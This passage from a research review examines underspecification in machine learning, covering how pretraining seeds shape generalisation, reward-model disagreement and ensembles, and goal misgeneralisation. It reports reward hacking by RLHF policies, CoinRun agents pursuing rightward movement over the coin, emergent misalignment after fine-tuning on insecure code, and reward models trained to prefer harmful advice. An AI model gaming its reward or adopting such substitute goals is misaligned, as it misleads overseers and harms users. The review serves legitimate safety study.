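‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖².

The penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. The two models had scored 0.10 and 0.07 without any copying, and they scored 0.28 and 0.27 with it.

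For comparison, the researchers trained the same two models to match the teacher's next-character probabilities on the same text. This brought each model's probabilities much closer to the teacher's, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.060 to 0.026 in one model and from 0.095 to 0.021 in the other. But out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was still only 0.07 for both. Making the penalty for mismatched probabilities five times as strong raised accuracy to no more than 0.11.

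This is a case of underspecification, because a model can closely reproduce another's outputs on familiar text without acquiring its ability to generalise from later training. But when the researchers copied the teacher's representation and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, the two models finished at 0.13 and 0.10. Fine-tuning evidently erased most of the gain unless training continued to tie the models to the teacher's representation.

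Copying a teacher could even connect regions that pretraining had kept apart. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world. Adding such statements afterwards did not help, as none of 25 runs exceeded 0.205. Copying a teacher that had seen both regions together raised one of these models from 0.08 to 0.32, even though its fine-tuning examples never mixed the regions.

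Models with poor representations seem to learn the fine-tuning task by distorting their existing representations. When Yang and Park penalised rapid changes to a model's fifth-layer activity during fine-tuning, many of these models could no longer learn the task even within a region. In-distribution accuracy, which had been close to its ceiling for most runs, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. It also correlated more strongly with out-of-distribution accuracy (0.67 instead of 0.51).

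### The evidence from Pythia

Yang and Park tested whether the copying result holds in language models trained on real text. They used the Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues had retrained from new seeds, taking the ten runs with 160 million parameters and the ten with 410 million. They fine-tuned the models on text that said which city each of 400 invented people lives in and which country each city belongs to. For 240 of the people, the text also included the question of which country the person lives in, with the answer. Yang and Park then asked the models this question about the other 160 people, so the models had to combine two facts they had only learned separately.

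With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 among the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 among the larger ones. Guessing would give 0.05. Each model was fine-tuned with only one seed, so unlike the experiment with cities, these results don't separate the effects of the two seeds.

Copying a representation helped again. In the weakest of the smaller models, copying at the tenth of its twelve layers raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. Tying the model to its own original representation gave 0.26, so part of the gain came from restraining change. In two weak larger models, copying at layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised accuracy from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56 in one, and from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55 in the other. Copying outputs made the models agree with their teachers on 92% to 96% of next tokens (words or pieces of words) but barely changed their accuracy.

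The method worked only at deep layers. At early layers, copying a good model did no better than tying the model to itself, and in a preliminary trial with stronger penalties it did worse. Yang and Park chose the later layers and weaker penalties after seeing that trial, and they scored each run by its best result during fine-tuning. Both choices could make the gains look larger than they would be in a fresh test, although the comparison runs were scored the same way.

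Most of the causal evidence comes from the artificial world, where a single map is the right representation for every task. There is no such agreed standard for representations of ordinary language. Even in the artificial world, copying raised poor models to only about 0.28, far below the 0.90 that true coordinates made possible. The researchers also found no reliable way to recognise a good representation in advance. Their best method was to try to read the answer to the new task directly from the pretrained model's activity, but the top tenth of runs by this measure included only 7 of the 15 best models. It is unknown whether pretraining seeds matter as much in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

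### Why typical runs might still agree

The size of F* would matter much less if training hardly ever reached most of it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes this possibility in terms of soft inductive biases, where a model family can express almost any function but strongly favors some. On this view, to predict how much runs will differ, we need to know how probable each function in F* is, because the number of functions is of little use alone.

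Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave reasons to expect a very uneven distribution. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes the function f. They adapted a result from information theory, according to which

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has an upper limit about a thousand times lower. An extreme case gives some intuition. If the final neuron has a large enough negative offset, the network answers "no" to everything, whatever most of its other parameters are. A complicated function requires many parameters to have particular values, so fewer settings compute it.

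Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The functions that appeared often were all simple. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), so the most common one accounted for about 1% of all random networks, compared with about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely.

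Volume accounts of generalisation are a geometric version of the same idea, in which the solutions that generalise well occupy most of the low-loss region of parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that large volume is better understood as a consequence of the simplicity bias than as a separate explanation.

Training does not choose parameters at random, however. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, selects almost uniformly among the settings that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested a version of this assumption. If it holds, the probability of reaching a function f that fits the training set S should be

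P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S.

For each experiment, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each classified every training example correctly, then counted how often each function appeared. They compared these frequencies with estimates of P(f | S) from a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks. The frequencies and estimates agreed closely for several types of network on images of digits and clothes, film reviews, and radar data. The estimated probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the trained networks mostly computed the tiny fraction of functions with the highest probabilities. Changing the optimiser or the number of examples per training step had smaller effects.

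This account predicts that runs should diverge often only when the competing rules are almost equally probable. If two rules fit the data and a run learns the first with probability p, two runs learn the same rule with probability p² + (1 − p)². If one rule is ten bits simpler, a is 1 and the actual probabilities are close to the bound, p is about 0.999 and two runs agree 99.8% of the time. The BERT runs fell into clusters of 88 and 12, so two random runs share a basin about 79% of the time, and the two basins were close in probability by this standard.

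Some of the earlier results fit the prediction. Nearly all the BERT runs misread passive sentences in the same way, and the ResNet-50 models hardly differed on photographs with altered brightness. But Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on about one in twenty ordinary test images, so even on familiar data the runs learned many different functions with similarly low error.

The experiments by Mingard and colleagues don't show whether typical runs also extrapolate alike. Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on the training examples and a set of ordinary test examples, even if they would have disagreed on every photograph from a different source. Adding shifted inputs to that set and repeating the experiment would test extrapolation more directly. The results on pixelated photographs, HANS and the 278 map-learning models suggest that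 the networks would often agree less on shifted inputs.

Agreement between runs would not guarantee a good outcome either. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* points out that whether a function generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set. A shortcut may be the simplest function that fits the training data. If location is a simpler rule than shape for the network that sorted stars from moons, a stronger preference for simplicity would lead to more runs learning location. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network generalised worse as the target function became more complex. Arguments that use simplicity to predict an AI system's goals likewise depend on which goal is simpler for that system.

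What counts as simple can also vary between runs. In the random-feature model, every run has the same strict preference for small parameters, but the parameter sizes needed to express a function depend on the run's random W, so different runs select different functions. Pretraining may have a similar effect on a larger scale. Yang and Park's 278 models had the same architecture and learned from the same statements, but a rule that was easy to learn from one model's map of the cities could be almost impossible to learn from another's.

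## Do reward models trained on the same human feedback agree on new outputs?

Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on people's judgments. If the pretraining seed affects what a model can later learn about cities or syntax, it may also affect which answers a reward model prefers. Developers use the reward model to train or steer another system, which may produce outputs unlike any that people have compared.

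### From comparisons to scores

Raters see a prompt x and two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and choose the better one. The reward model gives each output a score, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring output to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

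The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 101 and 100. Both predict that raters will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. We can add any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x without changing any predictions, so no number of such comparisons could determine the constant.

This ambiguity is harmless in most uses. A developer who picks the highest-scoring answer to a prompt picks the same answer with either model. Reinforcement learning is also unaffected, because the constant adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy. But a third model that scores the answers 0 and 1 would lead the developer to pick the other answer.

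Comparisons also allow this second kind of disagreement. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) that the two outputs in a pair often differ in many ways unrelated to the preference. If the better answer is also longer and friendlier, the rater's choice doesn't show which of these features mattered. In their sample of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, only 18% of the tokens that appeared in either answer appeared in both. Reward models could therefore rely on different features and still predict the raters' choices equally well.

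### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour, tested how much this happens in practice. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and which part of a large text collection the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

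Two of the three tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies from a digital assistant. The third task was to judge whether a news article supports its summary. The researchers trained the models for this task on individually labelled examples instead of comparisons, so the scores had no arbitrary constant.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation of their accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. The researchers then had the models for the two comparison tasks pick the best of 16 new outputs for each prompt. The table shows how often two models picked the same one.

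| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, shared pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
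| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds chose the same output less than half the time at every model size, compared with about 6% for random choices. Agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell as the models grew, so the fine-tuning seed seems to matter more in larger models.

These figures overstate the disagreement. Several of the 16 outputs may be almost equally good, so two models with similar preferences can easily pick different ones. When choosing between only two outputs, models pretrained with different seeds agreed 78% to 81% of the time.

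Some of the disagreement may already exist on outputs from the training distribution. Under Marx and colleagues' limit, two models that each mispredict 30% of human choices could disagree on up to 60% of comparisons.

A more informative measure is the score one reward model gives to the summary another ranks highest. With the 3-billion-parameter models, a random summary had an average reward of 0.67. The best of 64 summaries had an average reward of 2.88 under the model used to select it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 under models with different ones. The improvement over a random summary was therefore about 76% as large under models with different pretraining seeds as under the selecting model. For the smallest models the figure was 80%. The reward models largely agreed about what counts as an improvement, but between a fifth and a quarter of the apparent gain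 depended on which model was used to select the summary, and this share did not shrink with model size.

### Reward models that share a foundation

Two later studies varied only the fine-tuning. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), researchers trained one reward model with five random seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. The overall score varied by about 0.011 between seeds, but the score on Ties, a subset of questions with several equally good answers, varied by 0.072. When the researchers repeated the training with a fixed seed, the variation on Ties dropped to 0.008, so the seed caused most of the variation and the hardware caused very little.

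*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. The ten scores for a single answer typically had a variance of more than 3, or a standard deviation of nearly two points. The models could have differed this much just by adding different arbitrary constants to their scores, so the researchers also measured the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, where any constant cancels out. The gap also varied considerably, so constants were not the only cause. However, the gap can vary a good deal even when all the models agree on which answer is better.

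The ten models were also less independent than they may seem. Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned one network, Google's Gemma 2B, with an output layer that produced the score. They then froze the network and trained ten output layers on top of it, each with 2,048 weights. All ten models therefore share the same representations, so the experiment can't detect differences that arise in pretraining or in fine-tuning the network.

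Even the variation it did detect is hard to interpret. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, as with BERT's final classifier, so ten fully trained layers should make nearly identical predictions. But these layers trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so much of the spread may come from their random starting weights.

### Training against one reward model

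A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), asks what guarantees remain when developers optimise a reward model that fits the preference data well. In this kind of training, a program adjusts a policy, the language model that writes the outputs, to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and a small λ lets it move far. Reward hacking occurs when the policy earns a high predicted reward without a corresponding rise in true quality.

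Eisenstein and colleagues measured whether reinforcement learning widens the disagreement between reward models. They trained policies to write summaries, and every 2,000 steps they sampled five summaries per prompt and had the reward models rank them. The average rank correlation between models fell during training, and it fell most when λ was small. The correlation was substantially lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Part of the decline may instead come from the policy's summaries becoming more alike, which would make them harder to rank consistently.

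The disagreement matters because a policy trained against one reward model adapts to that model's errors. The researchers scored the finished policies with a larger T5 reward model. For assistant replies, policies trained against a single 220-million-parameter model had an average score of 1.43 when λ was 0.1. Reducing λ to 0.025, which allowed the policy to optimise the reward more strongly, lowered the average to −0.35. Policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 1.59 to 2.32 over the same range, and fell only to 2.25 when λ was 0.01. Policies could therefore be optimised further against larger reward models before their scores fell, even though the larger models disagreed with one another about as much as the small ones did.

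### What ensembles fix

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should make it harder for an output to succeed by exploiting a single model. Suppose five models all score one answer 0.8, while four of them score a second answer 0 and the fifth scores it 5. An ensemble that uses the mean still picks the second answer, because its mean is 1. An ensemble that uses the median picks the first answer, because the second answer's median is 0. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean also favors the first answer, because the second answer's score becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

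The arbitrary constant does matter for rules of this kind. If one model's scores for a prompt are all around 0 and another's are all around 100, the minimum always comes from the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero, so that 101 and 100 would move towards 0.5 and −0.5.

Each ensemble had five reward models that differed in either their fine-tuning seeds or their pretraining seeds. Each single reward model or ensemble picked one output from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, and the ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. The table shows how often the larger T5 evaluator preferred the picked output to one from the starting policy.

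| Task | Parameters per model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

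Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did best in every row. On summaries, five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model. The choice between the mean, the median and more cautious rules made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it.

Ensembles also delayed the collapse under reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and λ at 0.025, assistant replies scored an average of −0.35 with a single model, 0.04 with an ensemble of five models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 with an ensemble of five that had different pretraining seeds. But the pretraining-seed ensemble scored 1.75 when λ was 0.05, so its policy also got worse when a lower λ let it optimize the reward more strongly.

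The T5 evaluator had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models and may have shared some of their errors, so the researchers repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons. PaLM 2 also preferred outputs picked by ensembles to those picked by single models. The advantage of ensembles with different pretraining seeds over those with different fine-tuning seeds was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies. PaLM 2's judgments also showed more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator's.

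Banerjee and colleagues increased the penalty for moving away from the starting model wherever their ten output layers disagreed. They trained 80 small policies with this method and 80 with the ordinary one. Only 5% of the policies trained with their method ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 29% for the ordinary method, and the average reward was about the same. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the errors in the estimated rewards average zero and are independent across outputs.

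### Errors that every member shares

Real reward models violate that assumption, because they tend to make some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that policies acquired when they trained them against ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

- About half of the assistant replies were lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the human comparisons.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length.
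- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Raters' weak preferences may explain the summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly preferred copying, so a reward model that uses length or copying predicts their choices a little better. Reinforcement learning then amplified a weak preference until the summaries were far more extreme than any the raters had seen.

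The reward models' preference for lists seems more likely to come from a shared inductive bias. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so favouring them would have done little to improve the reward models' accuracy overall, though it may have helped on some kinds of prompt. Policies trained against three of the five individual reward models developed the habit of using lists, as did the policy trained against all five.

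Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can therefore shift toward outputs unlike the training data, where all the models err in the same direction.

Disagreement within the ensemble can't reveal such errors, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove in a few lines. Leaving aside constants for each prompt, let q be the true quality of an answer and e_j the error of judge j, so that the judge's score is q + e_j. For any quantity h that varies between answers,

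q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h).

The scores are the same whether the true quality is q or q + h. For example, if every judge gives lists an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists deserved that point. Unlike the constant C(x), this bonus differs between answers to the same prompt, so it can change which answer wins. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can show whether the bonus is a shared bias or a real difference in quality.

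The number of judges also matters less than it seems. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

J judges with correlation ρ are therefore equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges from several model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

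This estimate may be too pessimistic. The researchers used another learned reward model as their standard of quality, and they show that random errors in such a standard look exactly like errors shared by all the judges.

They also tested ensembles on school maths problems, where a program can check the answers. Five judges scored 32 answers to each problem, all written by a very small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of 120 problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the five other selection rules clearly beat the mean. Only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

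Even judges with different designs and training data can fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using the average judgment of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the Qwen model itself, so its judgments may have changed along with its answers, but the other three stayed fixed. The four had not learned from a shared set of human preferences, so shared feedback can't be the only reason ensembles fail.

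### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts from a pretrained model, called the base model, which can also push the reward model's judgments in a consistent direction. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how ten leading public reward models scored one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores for words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and "communion" covers relationships ("love", "friends").

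Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on prompts about the worst thing ever. In an earlier study, one developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love".

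Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the other two.

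The difference exists before any preference training. The researchers compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models assign to possible answers to the prompt about the greatest thing. In all 21 pairs, the Llama model gave "Freedom" a higher probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did, and the difference generally grew with model size.

Switching from Llama to Gemma changes the architecture and pretraining data as well as the random choices, so these results aren't directly comparable with those for different seeds. The researchers appear to have trained only one model per configuration, so some of the gap in their own experiments could be due to the seed. The seed is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears among the ten public models.

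One-word answers are an unusual test, but they expose preferences that accuracy scores may not reveal. There is no answer key for whether love or freedom is greater, and people may disagree about it too. An ensemble of reward models built from a single base model would probably share that model's bias. Mixing base models would reveal the disagreement, but the average score would then depend on which model families the developer included.

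## Do equally well-trained agents and assistants acquire different goals?

A reward model only scores outputs, but an agent acts, so an agent that generalises badly may skilfully carry out the wrong plan. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts that rule to earn more reward. Two policies can earn the same reward in training but pursue different goals. "Goal" here means the outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards, whether or not the system has desires or experiences.

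### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

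The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its capabilities in an unfamiliar environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward, R′, instead of the intended reward, R. In CoinRun, R is the reward for touching the coin, and R′ is a reward for moving right. If the agent had instead fallen into pits on the new levels, that would have been a failure of capability.

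To distinguish the two failures formally, Langosco and colleagues ask which kind of process better explains the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) P(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) P(d), summed over simple reactive rules d.

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and p_agent is larger than p_device. The researchers tested this definition on scripted paths in a small grid. They calculated a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The sums are too large to compute for most real environments, so the researchers diagnosed goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun by watching what the agents did.

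In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reported exact rates. Their agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In the original experiment, agents also missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

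The coin always lay beside a wall in training, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it went straight through all 114 times it reached one, which suggests that it was moving right. The network also has a critic, which estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. One training run had therefore replaced the coin with rightward movement in the agent's behavior and with the wall in the critic's estimates.

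### A bias that the runs share

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. The training data still left the goal underspecified, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and an agent that went for the coin would have done equally well. The failure is therefore not structural, since a structural failure is one that every good model must have. The agents learned the same wrong goal because they share an inductive bias, much as nearly all the BERT runs misread passive sentences. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitute goals are often easier to learn, because they depend on simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress.

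Armstrong and colleagues showed more directly that both goals fit the training data. They used a program to compare the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training with images from the new levels, for which it had no reward information. The program produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person chose the second, and an agent trained further on it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Some of the researchers work for the company that owns the program. The comparison with the standard agent is also uneven, because the retrained agent had practised on levels of the new kind.

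Agreement between a few training runs is weak evidence that a pipeline always produces the same goal. If five runs agree, the probability that another run produces a different goal could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

A little more variety in training can improve the outcome. Agents did much better when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team scattered the coin over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent could then handle coins anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before agents stopped relying on its usual location.

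### A thousand agents in a small maze

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it had learned to pursue colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The agent sees a shrunken image, and the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time.

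The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects stay visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. The random seed set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent played 1,000 test levels for each pair of objects. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident in about 20% of levels, so the researchers counted reaching one object first in 80% of levels as a full preference. The table shows four of the tests, each with 100 agents.

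| Goal in training | Background | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many agents showing no strong preference |
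| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

Most agents in the first two tests still reached an object quickly, so they differed in what they pursued, not in how well they could pursue it. This is underspecification in the sense that agents from different runs acquired different goals, whereas the CoinRun agents all acquired the same one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the agents respond to individual colour components rather than to colour or shape as people understand them. A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by its red component, its green component or both, and training determines arbitrarily which it uses. An agent that chooses a green line over a yellow gem seems to be following shape, but it may just be using the green component.

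This explains only part of the variation. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the account predicts, but the R² was only 0.56. For the last row of the table, the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation, because a red line on black is visible in only one component. But about half the agents pursued the yellow line and about half the red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

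Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Chance can't explain a strong preference across 1,000 test levels, even though the researchers searched many measurements for oddities. If such an agent appears in one of every 512 runs on average, a developer would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

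### Language models fine-tuned on bad code

Language models can also generalise in more than one way from narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It didn't arise when the training code was secure, or when the flawed code was framed as educational.

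Such training examples fit at least two rules. A model could follow the narrow rule of writing insecure code when someone asks for code, or the broad rule of giving harmful answers to any request. The examples don't show how to answer a question about boredom or money.

Models seem to share a bias towards the broad rule. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two much larger Qwen models. Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why. According to the summary in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), a model can learn the narrow rule if a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. But the broad rule achieves a lower loss for parameter changes of the same size, and it is more robust to small disturbances to the parameters. The preference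 for small parameters that broke ties in the example with x₁ and x₂ would therefore favour the broad rule.

If that bias is strong, repeated runs should mostly agree. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for exceptions. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules in the hope that some would lead to a different minimum of the training loss. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the advice better and behaved better on other questions.

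On a standard set of 24 questions, the largest such gap was 17 points on a 100-point scale. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Most of the apparent divergence came from using so few questions, which is also a weakness of small medical test sets. On the larger sets, runs that fitted the bad advice more closely generally behaved worse elsewhere.

This is evidence against large differences between schedules, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the effect of the seed. To measure it, researchers would need to fine-tune one model many times on the same bad advice, changing only the seed, and ask every copy several hundred questions. The maze experiments suggest they should also report the rare runs, not just the average.

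It is also debatable whether these models acquire a new goal. Fine-tuning might just erode their earlier safety training, returning them to their pretrained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the original pretrained one, question by question. On the larger question sets, their harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3, so a return to pretrained behaviour is not the whole explanation. Even fine-tuning on top-voted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the worst-rated answers did. Part of the effect may therefore come from narrow fine-tuning in general.

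The change is also easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers suppressed it by fine-tuning the misaligned model on a small number of correct answers, even when those answers came from a different subject. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may not be as easy to reverse. The training is also artificial. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on purely narrow data poorly represents how developers train models, and that experiments should mix in harmless data.

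### Reward models that come to prefer harm

Puri and Prakash found a similar effect in reward models. They took two public 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and fine-tuned them on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. In each pair, they labelled the harmful answer as the better one. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice.

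The original Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. It preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of pairs after the medical training and in 97.6% after the financial training. On the seven kinds of advice absent from each training set, the averages were 86.0% and 97.3%. A control model, which had learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, chose the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs.

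The change would barely have shown on a standard benchmark. The Llama-based model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training, both still higher than the unaltered Qwen-based model's 77.9. The altered models' scores on the benchmark's safety questions fell further, by 11.0 and 6.6 points respectively.

The new preference did not extend to every kind of harm. On pairs of answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medical version chose the harmful answer in 17% of cases and the financial version in 37%. Even on questions asking for ordinary advice about relationships, the medical version preferred the harmful answer only 55% of the time. The medical version seems to have learned a rule broader than "prefer bad medical advice" but narrower than "prefer harm".

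These models don't demonstrate underspecification in the same way as the maze agents, because the altered and original models learned from different data. Puri and Prakash also ran almost every configuration only once, so we can't tell from the results whether the same advice would flip with a new seed. There is some reason to check, because in the politeness control, sound answers led harmful ones by only 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3, compared with an average of 37 points in the original Llama-based model. A fairly small change could therefore reverse many individual judgments.

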